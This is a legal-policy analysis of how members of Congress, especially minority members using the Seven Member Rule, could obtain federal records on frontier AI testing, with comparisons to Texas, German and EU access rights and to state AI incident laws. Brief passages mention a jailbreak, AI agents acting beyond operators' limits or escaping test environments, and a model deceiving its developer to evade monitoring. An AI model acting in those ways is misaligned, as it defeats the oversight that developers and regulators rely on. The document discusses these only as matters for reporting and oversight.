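The Commerce Department can also compel AI companies to act. On June 12, 2026, it ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees in the United States, from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Officials cited an undisclosed security concern, later described as a narrow "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so within hours it shut the models off for everyone. The department lifted the restrictions after 18 days of private negotiation.

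The department should therefore have the order, the evidence behind it, and its correspondence with Anthropic. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 keeps much of this kind of material from the public, but it requires the department to make information it obtained through export controls available to a committee with jurisdiction if the chair or the *ranking minority member* asks. The committee's members generally may not disclose confidential material further.

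This right is unusually strong for a minority because one person can use it without the chair's approval. It probably covers what Anthropic told the department, but perhaps not what officials wrote to one another. A ranking member who sued after being refused would face the same dispute as the hotel plaintiffs over whether the injury was personal or institutional.

### Purchases, nuclear tests and agencies' own use

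Agencies also learn about frontier models as customers. In the summer of 2025, the Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. That August, GSA, the agency in the hotel case, arranged for civilian agencies to use OpenAI's and Anthropic's products for $1. The prices and contract ceilings are public, but much of the rest usually isn't, including detailed terms of use and agencies' own performance tests.

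Tom's Hardware reports that in March 2026 the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons. A federal judge later called the move "Orwellian". Legislators might want the department's records because they could show whether officials had found a security problem or were punishing a supplier over contract terms. Litigation may bring out some of those records, but only the ones the parties need for their case.

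The Energy Department has expertise that companies lack, because its laboratories design nuclear weapons. Its National Nuclear Security Administration has tested Anthropic's models for dangerous nuclear knowledge since 2024. In August 2025, the two announced a tool they had built to detect worrying conversations about nuclear weapons. Anthropic described the tool publicly, but the most sensitive test questions and answers will probably stay secret. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about weapon design is classified as soon as anyone creates it, including a private company.

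Information about agencies' own use of AI is the easiest to find. The Advancing American AI Act of 2022 requires agencies to keep inventories of their AI uses and to publish the inventories as far as practicable. GAO reported in 2025 that the number of uses at 11 agencies had grown from 571 to 1,110 in a year, and the number of generative AI uses from 32 to 282. White House rules exempt the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies from the yearly public lists.

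An inventory entry describes a use briefly and may reveal little about whether the system works or what officials did with its output. The advocacy group Democracy Forward sued four agencies for this kind of information in October 2025, according to the law firm Mintz (2025). The group wanted to learn how far the administration had relied on AI tools in its effort to cut regulations.

### Intelligence warnings

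Intelligence agencies have published several conclusions about AI, usually without the evidence. In June 2026 the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned in a joint statement that AI could strengthen attacks on advanced systems within months, according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. On September 8 the FBI, the NSA and CISA accused Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from American models through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. They called the campaign "aggressive, malicious and targeted", according to the Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

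To make the September accusation responsibly, the agencies must have had evidence of which models the developers had copied and who had done it. Some of that evidence probably came from the American companies, which can see suspicious patterns in their own traffic. A member of Congress who wants to judge whether the accusation is sound, or learn what the government plans to do about it, needs the underlying material.

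### The cryptography disclosure

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said they had promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government and had consulted it closely on what to disclose and when (Anthropic, 2026). They did not name the algorithms, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

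The companies saw no immediate threat to the public, and the weaknesses do not affect the newer federal standards designed to resist quantum computers. But the NSA had warned that week of a "significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic rush to tighten AI safeguards after finding cryptography flaws*. Both can be true if nobody can exploit the weaknesses yet but someone could before organizations replace the affected systems.

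The statement supports some reasonable guesses about what is in the government's files. The NSA could hardly have judged the threat, or urged a faster switch to the new standards, without knowing which kinds of cryptography are affected. Agencies should also have the companies' reports and the correspondence about disclosure, which would show when officials first learned of the weaknesses and whether they asked the companies to stay quiet. It is less certain that the government has the full methods, since the companies said only that they had reported the weaknesses and restricted access to the findings.

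The files may also show another disagreement, over cryptography research. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) cites a New York Times report that the NSA had asked both companies to suspend their work in this area. The companies' statement defended continuing such work. If the NSA did make that request, Congress would have good reason to ask on what authority it did so and how the companies answered.

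Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had explained similar discoveries publicly. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* described new attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected any system in use, so explaining them posed little danger. The December findings do concern cryptography in use, and publishing the methods could help attackers, so the public learns less about these findings even though they matter more to it.

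That is a good reason for secrecy toward the public, but a weaker one for secrecy toward Congress, which routinely handles classified information. The companies did not mention Congress in their statement. Some members may know more than the public because the executive branch must by law keep the two intelligence committees informed of intelligence activities. It is debatable whether that duty covers a company's voluntary report to the NSA. Members of other committees, including the two oversight committees that can use § 2954, have no comparable assurance of a briefing.

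### What members have asked

Members of both parties have asked about frontier AI, mostly through hearings and letters. In September 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren questioned the Defense Department about its contract with xAI, whose chatbot Grok had posted antisemitic messages that summer. In January 2026 Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, testified before a House Science subcommittee about the administration's planned proposals for a national AI law. Roll Call's *White House holds back on national AI framework specifics* (2026) reported that Kratsios gave few details and no date.

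On June 26, Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wrote to Kratsios and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, asking them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He argued that CAISI's reports on DeepSeek had helped American companies avoid unsafe software. The Kimi K3 assessment came out four weeks later, perhaps as a partial response or perhaps by coincidence. According to La Nación, members of Congress were asking in August why the reports had stopped.

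Five Democratic senators, Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Christopher Coons and Mark Kelly, sent a more detailed letter on August 3 to six officials, including the Secretaries of State, the Treasury and Commerce. The Office of Senator Schiff (2026) published the letter's nine questions, most of them prompted by the June restrictions on Anthropic. The senators asked what standards and legal powers the administration uses to restrict a model, which officials decide, and how a company can contest the decision. They also asked how agencies record the changes they press developers to make, including changes requested informally under threat of export controls. That last question may be the most useful, because an official who makes such a demand by telephone might leave no document to request later.

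The senators gave the officials 30 days to reply and invited them to put secrets in a classified annex. No public reply to Budd or the five senators is known. The officials may have answered privately, but the administration had still not released the framework in October, when two Democratic senators wrote to ask how much industry had influenced it. Gold (2026), in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*, described that letter as part of a sustained push for answers.

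Neither Budd nor the five senators invoked the Seven Member Rule, which the five could have used only if all of them sat on the Senate oversight committee. Members may have used the rule to request AI records in other cases without the public knowing, since neither they nor the agencies have to disclose such requests.

Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, with at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). From January, their committee chairs can subpoena what these letters requested, and Republicans like Budd will be writing letters from the minority.

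### Reports that defense laws require

Congress can also get information without asking each time by requiring reports in the annual defense authorization act. The fiscal year 2026 act required the Defense Department to set up an AI Futures Steering Committee to study systems more advanced than today's, including artificial general intelligence. The committee is to consider how the military should adopt and control them, and the Secretary must report its findings by January 31, 2027. The fiscal year 2025 act requires yearly reports through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

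Both reports go to the "congressional defense committees", meaning the Armed Services and Appropriations committees of each chamber. Minority members of those committees should therefore see them without needing a vote. The term does not include the oversight committees. Neither requirement covers CAISI's test results or the companies' reports on cryptography, because both requirements concern what the Defense Department plans or does with AI, not what civilian testers have learned about commercial models.

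## How would a Seven Member Rule request for AI test results fare?

The following example is hypothetical. In February 2027, seven members of the House oversight committee write to the Secretary of Commerce under § 2954. They ask for the results of CAISI's tests on one frontier model, here called Model A, and for CAISI's correspondence with the model's developer. The department refuses, and the members sue in the federal district court in Washington.

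### Who could sign

Republicans will be the minority on both oversight committees from January 2027. NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026) names Robert Garcia of California as the expected chair of the House committee. Two Texans, Brandon Gill and Pat Fallon, are competing to be the committee's top Republican. Santaliz (2026), in *Next GOP battle*, calls the winner President Trump's "first line of defense" against the committee's investigations.

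House committees usually mirror the party balance of the chamber, according to National Law Review's *Congressional Oversight Following the Midterm Elections* (2026). Democrats won about 60 percent of House seats. If the committee stays near its present size, Republicans will have somewhat fewer than 20 members on it and need seven signatures to make a request. On the Senate committee, they will probably have six or seven members and need five signatures.

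The House order that requires the chair to join any request lapses in January unless the new House renews it. Democrats have little reason to shield a Republican administration from Republican questions, but they may want to keep control of the committee's requests. If they renew the order, Republicans would need Garcia's signature and at least six of their own.

Republicans may be reluctant to embarrass their own President, but Senator Budd's letter about CAISI's reports shows that some of them want its work made public. The signers also need not all come from one party. There should be more than seven of them, because the government argued in the hotel case that a request fails once fewer than seven requesters remain, and eight of the committee's current members, five Republicans and three Democrats, will not serve in the next Congress.

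Democrats would need the rule less in the majority. The committee's current rules let the chair issue a subpoena after only consulting the ranking member, and National Law Review does not expect the new majority to give up that power. If Commerce defied the subpoena, the House would still lack a settled cause of action. The committee could reduce that problem by voting to make the same request under § 2954, which requires the agency to answer requests from the committee as well as from seven members. If the House also authorized a lawsuit, the committee could rely on the *McGahn* ruling for standing. No court is known to have decided such a case.

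### Commerce and the Super Intelligence Force

Commerce is an executive department and therefore an "Executive agency" under 5 U.S.C. § 105, so it has to answer for CAISI's files.

The request should give both of CAISI's names, since the administration renamed it in 2026. It should also ask the department to search for "Super Intelligence" and "SI" as well as "AI". Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New 'Super Intelligence Force' On AI* reports that an executive order of September 29 told agencies to use the new terms instead of "AI" in official communications.

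Suppose CAISI had sent its findings on Model A to the Super Intelligence Force, and the members asked the force for them. Trump announced the force on October 4, 2026, to coordinate the government's work on advanced AI. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it, and *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists Vice President Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the force's reported charter gives it 120 days to send Trump a report on AI risks and standards for advanced models. If the 120 days run from the announcement, the report is due on February 1, 2027.

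The force is not a department or a government corporation, so the members would have to show that it is an independent establishment, the only other kind of agency that § 105 lists. That would be difficult because the President created the force without a statute, its leaders hold other government jobs, and its reported tasks are to coordinate and recommend. In *Maloney*, the D.C. Circuit noted that the hotel plaintiffs had not sought information from the President, and it cited § 105 in the same passage. A judge could treat a request to a body that reports to the President as a request to the President.

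The members would have a better argument if the force had begun giving orders to agencies or companies. But they would need evidence of its activities, as CREW does in its case about DOGE, and the White House has published little about the force.

Requesters could avoid the problem by asking other agencies for copies. Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson* names three leaders besides Clayton, from the Federal Trade Commission, the Defense Department and the Office of Personnel Management. Section 2954 applies to those agencies, and because it covers "information" rather than "records", the agencies could not easily refuse on the ground that a document in their files belongs to the White House. Advice prepared for the President could still be privileged, even if an agency holds the copy.

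### Writing the letter and the complaint

Commerce might object that AI testing belongs to the House Science Committee, which handled the 2026 bill on CAISI. The members should therefore quote the parts of House Rule X that give their own committee jurisdiction.

Procurement is probably the best link to the committee's jurisdiction. GSA and the Defense Department buy frontier models, so the members could ask whether either agency saw CAISI's results before signing its contracts. Rule X also covers "public information and records", so the members can ask why CAISI stopped publishing its evaluations. A request based only on the dangers of AI would be easier to refuse. If the committee's oversight plan for the new Congress mentions AI testing, the members should quote that too, although the majority will write the plan.

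The letter should say that it is not a FOIA request, because after the members sued over the hotel letters, GSA tried to treat those letters as FOIA requests. It should also say that each signer is asking for a copy. The hotel plaintiffs gave GSA five days to answer. Allowing thirty days would burden the members little and make it harder for Commerce to say it had no time.

A complaint seeking AI test results would need careful drafting. The hotel plaintiffs wrote that GSA's refusal had impeded "the oversight and legislative responsibilities that have been delegated to them by Congress". Judge Ginsburg quoted that sentence in his dissent as proof that the injury was to the House. Elsewhere in the complaint, the plaintiffs wrote that GSA had "deprived the plaintiffs of information to which they are entitled by law", which is closer to what they had to prove.

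A new complaint could give each plaintiff a separate paragraph. For example, a paragraph might say that Representative Smith asked for Model A's test results to prepare for a hearing on agencies' purchases of the model, did not receive them, and had to question witnesses without them. That describes both one person's loss and the type of harm Congress wanted to prevent, which the D.C. Circuit's test for informational injury requires. The complaint should not suggest that Smith wanted the results for private purposes, because that would be untrue and § 2954 does not cover private curiosity.

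### Two predictions on standing

Under Judge Millett's reasoning in *Maloney*, the seven members would have standing because they asked for the results and Commerce refused. Commerce might argue that the results are sensitive or that the developer objects, but Millett would leave those arguments for the merits. If Commerce released only a summary, the members could still sue for the rest.

On Judge Rao's reasoning, the court would dismiss the case at the start because the members wanted the results for oversight, which she considers a power of Congress as an institution. Neither separate paragraphs in the complaint for each plaintiff nor the clear command in § 2954 would change that. In her May 2026 opinion in *Neguse*, Rao assumed for the sake of argument that the detention rider gives individual members "some type of right" but still concluded that they could not sue over its denial. The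 seven would have to persuade Garcia to issue a subpoena and then the House to enforce it.

Neither opinion is binding. A broad ruling in *Neguse* would probably settle the matter, but without one the result would depend heavily on which judge got the case.

### What the members would receive

The table lists the likely outcome for each kind of document if the members overcame the standing problem and the government's other threshold defenses, or if Commerce decided to cooperate.

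| Document | Likely result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Dates and types of tests on Model A | Release | Basic facts about how CAISI runs its program |
| Unclassified scores | Release, perhaps in confidence | CAISI's own factual findings |
| CAISI's agreement with the developer | Release with redactions | Mostly terms of a government program, with some business details |
| Developer's technical descriptions of Model A | Redaction or a private viewing | Trade secrets, though § 2954 probably permits disclosure to the members |
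| Developer's reports of safety incidents | Redaction | Details that could help an attacker |
| Test questions and methods for defeating safeguards | Withholding or a private viewing | Leaks could help attackers and spoil the tests |
| Staff drafts and recommendations | Mostly withholding | Privilege for internal deliberations |
| Legal advice and advice to the President | Withholding | Attorney-client and presidential privilege |
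| Classified findings | Withholding | The President's control of national security secrets |

The test scores should be the easiest of the important documents to get. The developer could argue that they reveal how its model works, but the Trade Secrets Act probably would not stop Commerce from giving them to the members.

A more specific law might protect the developer. Federal laboratories often work with companies under cooperative research agreements, and the statute governing those agreements restricts disclosure of a partner's trade secrets. NIST has not published its agreements with the AI companies, so outsiders cannot tell whether that statute applies. The members should request the agreement with Model A's developer along with the scores, because without it they will have trouble judging any claim of confidentiality.

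CAISI would have a good practical reason to protect its test questions. It recently worked with Scale AI, a company that supplies AI training data, on 600 chemistry questions whose answers could have harmless or harmful uses. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale tested about 30 frontier models on them and the best were roughly 67 percent accurate. Scale's head of policy said the models must not have seen the questions before. If a member leaked them, developers could train new models on them, and high scores would no longer mean much.

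But § 2954 has no exception for test questions, and no privilege clearly covers unclassified ones. Commerce would do better to offer to give the members the scores in writing and let them read the questions in a secure room. A judge would probably encourage that compromise before ruling on an unwritten exception.

The correspondence could reveal more than the scores. On October 16, 2026, NIST, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA published voluntary practices for companies that train and test AI agents. The practices define a control incident as an AI agent taking significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's limits, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the agencies also asked companies to report such incidents and near-misses to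 CAISI and the NSA. CAISI's file on Model A might therefore include an account of the model getting out of its test environment.

Commerce would argue that companies would stop reporting incidents if members of Congress could read the reports. That is a serious concern for a voluntary system, but § 2954 has no exception for voluntary reports. The privilege for internal deliberations probably would not protect the reports either, because the companies are outside the government and write to protect their own interests. A judge could order Commerce to release the reports after removing details that would help someone repeat the incident.

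### A lone senator and a FOIA request

If one Republican senator, acting alone, asked for the same material, the Office of Legal Counsel's opinions would allow Commerce to decline, and the senator could not sue. Even Millett's reasoning would not help, because it depends on a statute that entitles the requester to the information. The senator could look for five members of the Senate oversight committee to make the request, or file a FOIA request.

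Under FOIA, standing would no longer be a problem, and any one of the seven House members could file. But the member would probably get fewer documents, because most of the developer's letters would probably fall under the exemption for confidential commercial information. That exemption covers information obtained from outsiders, so it should not cover scores that CAISI produced itself, unless they reveal something confidential that the developer supplied.

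The members should send the § 2954 request and a FOIA request on the same day, in separate letters. If a judge then dismissed the § 2954 claim for lack of standing, the FOIA claim could continue. But the government could argue that the FOIA claim is an adequate remedy, which would rule out a suit under the APA, though FOIA's exemptions weaken that argument.

### A request for classified assessments

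If the results were in a classified assessment, the two predictions about standing would stay the same, but the members would probably not get the assessment even if they had standing. They might learn its date and see an unclassified summary. FOIA could be more useful here because it expressly lets a judge review the classification.

This version of the example may become more common. Outlook India cites a Washington Post report that intelligence agencies have sought a bigger role in evaluating advanced models. If the NSA takes over tests that CAISI now runs, members could find it harder to get the same facts about a model. They would depend more on colleagues on the intelligence committees, who may receive briefings they cannot share.

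### Litigation and model releases

The hotel dispute lasted more than six years from the request under § 2954 to the Supreme Court's final order, without a ruling on the merits. AI developers release major models every few months. If Model A's developer released one every five months, it would release about 15 more during a case that long. By then, Model A's scores would be useless to an agency deciding whether to buy the model.

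The members could ask for a quick interim order, as the *Neguse* plaintiffs did. Judge Cobb ruled for those plaintiffs less than five months after they sued. Her order let members visit detention centers while the case continued, and a later ruling could stop the visits. But if a judge ordered Commerce to hand over test results, an appeals court that reversed the order could not undo the disclosure. Judges are therefore less willing to order disclosure before deciding the case.

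The members could instead ask for a final judgment without a trial, since their dispute with Commerce would be mostly about the law. The hotel plaintiffs also asked for one, but their request could not succeed once the judge found that they lacked standing.

They might also ask Commerce to keep sending results for later versions of Model A. A court could easily hold that § 2954 covers only information the agency has when it answers, so sending a new letter after each release would be safer. The House order on signatures, if renewed, would apply to every new letter.

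Old results could still show whether officials knew about a dangerous ability before the company released Model A, and what they told the company to do about it. A committee investigating a later accident would want to know that even years afterwards. A judgment for the members would also help the next group that requests the same kinds of documents about a newer model.

### What the letter could achieve without a judgment

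A written refusal would prove that the members asked and received nothing, and it would force Commerce to give reasons that the members could test. The members could also take the refusal to Garcia and ask for a subpoena. He would have more reason to issue one if both Republicans and Democrats had signed the letter.

Most known successes under the rule, including the Whitewater records and the first hotel lease records, came without a lawsuit. For AI test results, the most likely compromise is a private briefing where the members can see the scores but not keep copies. That might be enough for a member who wants to know whether Model A can help someone build a weapon, but it would not be enough for a member who wants to prove it publicly.

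The administration has signaled that it will resist oversight by Democrats. In November 2026, White House Counsel Will Scharf told agencies to get approval from two White House offices before any staff agree to appear before a congressional committee (Caputo 2026, *White House requires signoff before staffers testify to Congress*). The memo, quoted in IBTimes UK's *White House Blocks Federal Employees From Answering Subpoenas*, sets no deadline for approval. The quoted rule covers appearances before committees, not documents, and does not clearly cover a private briefing for seven members. Commerce's lawyers might still ask the White House before answering any request.

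A week earlier Scharf had warned Democrats that some oversight could lead to criminal liability, and a federal prosecutor told Garcia and three senators to preserve their records, according to the law firm Sheppard's *The Stiff Arm Is Out Already* (2026). Republican signers are less likely to receive such letters, so a Republican-led request may have a better chance of a negotiated answer, though Republicans have less political reason to make the request.

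Publicity would work faster than a lawsuit but less reliably. If the members published their letter, reporters would ask the developer about Model A's results. A company with good results might release them, much as OpenAI's chief executive chose to reveal that the government had tested Astra, but one with bad results would have a strong incentive to withhold them.

The members could also ask the developer directly, since it probably knows at least some of the results. Section 2954 does not bind private companies, but a subpoena from Garcia would. For this reason, Sheppard expects committees to turn to companies when agencies refuse to cooperate. The Justice Department could try to stop the developer from complying, as it did with AT&T in 1976, but it would have to file the lawsuit itself.

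## How could legislators be given a stronger right to AI information?

Some legislators have stronger individual rights to government information than members of Congress do. A single state legislator in Texas can demand an agency's confidential files, a member of the German parliament can sue the government for refusing to answer a question, and members of the European Parliament have won access to parts of government contracts. Congress could give its own members some of these rights, but others depend on courts that are not bound by Article III's limits on standing.

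### Confidential files in Texas

Section 552.008 of the Texas Government Code gives each state legislator special access to government records. According to FindLaw's copy of the section, a public body "shall provide public information, including confidential information" to any legislator who says the request is for legislative purposes. The legislator does not need co-signers or a seat on a particular committee. The duty applies to counties and cities as well as state agencies, under the definitions in the Texas Legislature's *Government Code*.

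In return, the agency may make the member sign a confidentiality agreement. The agreement can require the member to store the material securely, limit copies and use it only for the stated purpose. A member who doubts that the material is legally confidential can ask the state attorney general, who has 45 business days to decide. The member, the agency or a company that claims to own the information can appeal to a court in Travis County. If the material turns out not to be confidential, the agreement no longer covers it.

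Enforcement is weaker. Texas lets any requester ask a court for mandamus when an agency refuses to supply public information, according to MuckRock's *Texas, USA*. But the Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025) notes that an agency faces no penalty for refusing a legislator. It describes a bill proposed by Senator Royce West to let legislators complain to the attorney general, who could order disclosure and fine an agency up to $5,000 a day.

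Legislators can also lose on technicalities. After a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde in May 2022, Senator Roland Gutierrez sued the state police for records of their response. The Texas Tribune's *Texas state police can keep Uvalde records secret for now, judge rules* (2022) reported that a judge ruled against him that August because he had not filed his request properly. She did not decide whether the police could keep the records secret. News organizations that had sued separately later won an order to release the records, according to ProPublica's *Texas Judge Orders Release of Uvalde Shooting Records*.

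The special access also does not extend to records that another law removes entirely from the public information act. For this reason, Attorney General Paxton concluded in opinion *KP-0465* that legislators probably cannot use § 552.008 to get confidential complaint files from the Texas Ethics Commission. Legislators can still see records that the act covers but exempts from public release.

### Unanswered questions in Germany

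In Germany, the constitution gives members of the Bundestag, the federal parliament, the right to question the government. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Federal Government’s refusal to disclose number of staff posted abroad* (2022) describes a suit by a member from the Free Democratic Party who had asked how many people the domestic intelligence agency had posted abroad in each year from 2015 to 2019. The government refused to tell him, even in classified form. It argued that foreign intelligence services piece together small facts, and that this number might be one of them.

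The court ruled for him in 2022. It accepted that small facts can reveal more when combined, but said the government had to explain why this one might matter, since otherwise it could use the same argument to withhold anything. The government also pointed to the parliamentary panel that oversees the intelligence agencies, but the judges said the panel adds to members' rights and does not replace them, partly because it needs majorities to act. They also said parliament and government share responsibility for protecting state secrets, so the government could not refuse merely because more people would see the answer.

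American agencies would probably make similar arguments about a classified AI test, and American judges would be more likely to accept them. The German court also does not let the government add reasons after it has refused a request. Under that rule, GSA could not have refused the hotel records in a letter that ignored § 2954 and then defended the refusal in court on grounds the letter did not give.

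The government can still withhold information to protect its internal decision-making, the fundamental rights of other people and the security of the state. The member in the 2022 case asked only for a declaration that the refusal had violated his rights, and he got it about two years after the refusal.

Parliamentary groups can sue too. *The Federal Government’s refusal to provide information on the Deutsche Bahn AG* (2017), from Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, reports that the government violated the rights of both the applicants and the Bundestag by giving incomplete answers about the national railway and financial supervision. In a case about a parliamentary investigation, the court held that two groups could not sue over their own rights but could sue on behalf of the Bundestag. In *Raines*, Senator Byrd and his colleagues would have needed a similar rule, because they were trying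 to defend the powers of a Congress that had outvoted them.

### European contracts and the AI Office

Members of the European Parliament can sue under a 2001 regulation that gives the public access to documents held by EU institutions. In 2021 some of them requested the European Commission's contracts for Covid-19 vaccines, which covered more than a billion doses. The Commission released copies with passages blacked out. The members sued, and a group of private citizens brought a parallel case.

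The EU's General Court ruled partly for both groups in July 2024, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Commission did not give the public sufficiently wide access* (2024). The Commission had hidden parts of the clauses under which governments would reimburse vaccine makers for damages the companies had to pay. The court found that the Commission had not shown how wider access would harm the companies commercially, and that the reason for the clauses was already public. It also held that the requesters needed the names of the EU's negotiators to check for conflicts of interest. But it let the Commission withhold other terms, including those on intellectual property and delivery schedules, according to the European Commission's *Statement by the Commission on the General Court's judgments*.

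The Commission appealed. In June 2026 an adviser to the higher court recommended rejecting the appeals (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Advocate General Rantos*, 2026). His opinion does not bind the judges, and no judgment had been reported by early December, five years after the requests.

This right is also limited to documents. Tiemo Wölken, a German member of the European Parliament, asked for internal documents explaining why the Commission had dropped a proposed law on patents in early 2025. The Commission said it had only one, the minutes of a closed meeting, and refused to release it. *Еврокомиссию обвинили в сокрытии переписки по поводу отмены закона о патентах* (2026), from the Ukrainian outlet Европейская правда, reports that at a hearing in November 2026 his lawyer called it implausible that officials had not written any emails about such a contested decision. The Commission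 replied that Wölken had not clearly specified which documents he wanted. A right to ask questions, like the Bundestag's, would have let him ask the Commission why it dropped the proposal.

The same regulation covers the EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to this office. It may therefore hold reports about American models that members of Congress have trouble getting at home. Anything the office released under the regulation would be public, so members could read it.

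The vaccine ruling suggests that the AI Office could not withhold an incident report just because a company would prefer secrecy. It would have to explain how disclosing a particular passage would cause harm, which would be difficult if the developer had already described the incident publicly. Technical details of a model would be easier to protect, like the intellectual-property terms in the vaccine contracts. The AI Act also requires the Commission to protect trade secrets it receives from developers.

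The Commission might argue that incident reports are confidential as a class. It made that argument about a risk report that the social media platform X had filed under another EU law, and refused even to assess whether it could release parts of the report to a journalist. The European Ombudswoman, who investigates complaints against EU institutions, found that approach unreasonable, according to Digital Watch's *European Ombudsman criticises Commission over X risk report access*, but her findings are not binding. EU courts have accepted a general presumption of secrecy for some kinds of files, but no court is known to have decided whether it covers the AI Office's incident reports.

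### Why these courts hear legislators

Article III limits only federal courts. The Supreme Court confirmed in *ASARCO v. Kadish* (1989) that state courts can hear cases whose plaintiffs would lack standing in federal court. Texas has its own standing rules, but a Texas judge does not have to ask whether a legislator's injury would satisfy *Raines*.

German law treats a dispute between state organs as an ordinary kind of case, called an *Organstreit*. Applicants must claim that another organ violated or directly threatened their rights or those of the body they belong to. The court turns some applicants away, but holding a right by virtue of office helps a German legislator bring a case. In the United States, it may be a reason to deny a legislator standing.

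The vaccine case is closest of the three to existing federal law. Like members of Congress who sue under FOIA, the members in that case used a right that private citizens also had and did not claim any injury to parliament. Congress could copy the Texas right of access, but members would have to enforce it in federal courts, where they would need standing. An American version of the *Organstreit* would probably need a constitutional amendment or a major change in the Supreme Court's view of Article III.

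### What state AI laws tell legislatures

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require developers of frontier models to report serious safety incidents to the state. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the Illinois law as largely following the other two. None of these laws lets an individual legislator demand a report.

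| Law | Who receives incident reports | Usual deadline | What the legislature can expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | Yearly anonymized summary from 2027; officials may share individual reports |
| New York's RAISE Act | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Yearly reports from that office |
| Illinois's SB 315 | The state's emergency management agency and Attorney General | 72 hours | Yearly anonymized summary from 2029; officials may share individual reports |

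The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives legislators little right to demand information about AI incidents. Reportable incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The emergency agency and the Attorney General "may" send these reports to the legislature after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets and security. The law exempts the reports from public-records requests, including those filed by legislators. The yearly summary combines incidents and removes names, so it may not reveal which company's model was involved.

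Large developers must also send the agency a summary, usually every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. Only officials with a specific need to know may see these summaries. The law creates no private right to sue over violations, and only the Attorney General can seek civil penalties for failing to report.

Legislators will still learn more than they did before. Large developers must publish their safety plans, and from 2028 they must hire outside auditors and publish redacted audit reports. But a legislator who suspects that the redactions hide something important has no special right to the full report.

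A clause like Texas's would fix much of this. Illinois exempts incident reports from disclosure under its public-records law, but the law still covers them, so under the reasoning in *KP-0465* a special right of access for legislators could include them. The state could let legislators read the reports under a confidentiality agreement while keeping them from the public.

Members of Congress may benefit indirectly, because Illinois officials can also send incident reports to the federal government. Once a federal agency had a copy, the members named in § 2954 could ask for it.

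### Rights for individual members

No pending federal AI bill is known to give individual members of Congress a right to sue for information. Such a right would fit most naturally in the House Science Committee's bill to give CAISI a statutory basis or in Representatives Gottheimer and Lawler's bill to make model reviews mandatory. Any bill not enacted before this Congress ends in early January 2027 will have to be reintroduced in the next.

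Suppose a new bill required CAISI to give its test results within 30 days to any member of the House Science Committee who asks. Congress cannot give standing to someone without an injury, but this clause would give members a right to the results, which the agency could violate by withholding them. A member who was refused could then sue under Judge Millett's reasoning in *Maloney*, but not under Judge Rao's, because she considers oversight the work of Congress as a whole.

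The drafters could add an express right to sue. That would settle the dispute over whether legislators have a cause of action and make it harder for a judge to dismiss the case under equitable discretion. Texas passed a similar clause in 2025 for members of boards that govern public bodies. Counsel Stack's *Texas Statutes* shows that a board member whose request fails may ask a district court for mandamus. In federal court, an express right to sue would help only a member who already had standing. The Line Item Veto Act included such a right, but Byrd's group still lost for lack of standing.

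Limiting the right to fewer members might help more. If only the committee's chair and ranking member could ask, a refusal would not injure every member of Congress equally. But a right that comes with a position looks more like the committee's right than the person's. The bill could address this by letting members who ask keep their claim after they leave office, as Powell kept his claim to back pay. An agency would then have to give confidential test results to a private citizen, which few members would want to defend.

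Congress could also state the harm it wants to prevent, such as having to vote on an AI bill without knowing what the government's tests found. This would help members meet the D.C. Circuit's test for informational injury, but it would not bind the court, because under *TransUnion* judges must decide for themselves whether a harm is real. The statement could also hurt the members, since Judge Ginsburg would read a reference to voting and legislation as proof that the injury belonged to the House.

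These additions would strengthen a suit before a judge who already accepts that a statute can give a legislator a personal right to information, but none would be likely to persuade a judge who agrees with Rao.

A federal version would also need to change the Texas confidentiality agreement, because an agency could not sue a member of Congress for reading a secret test result aloud on the House floor. The federal version could instead rely on House and Senate ethics rules, since each chamber can discipline its own members.

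### Permission from the chamber

Congress could instead accept that the injury belongs to the institution and let a minority sue on its behalf. The House might adopt a rule allowing any seven members of a committee to subpoena AI test results and to sue for the House if an agency defied the subpoena. The D.C. Circuit accepted in the AT&T case that the House could choose a member to act for it.

This approach does not require Congress to create standing, because the House is itself injured when someone defies a valid subpoena. It should also be easier to reconcile with Rao's view, because she accepts that a house can delegate its investigative power to its committees.

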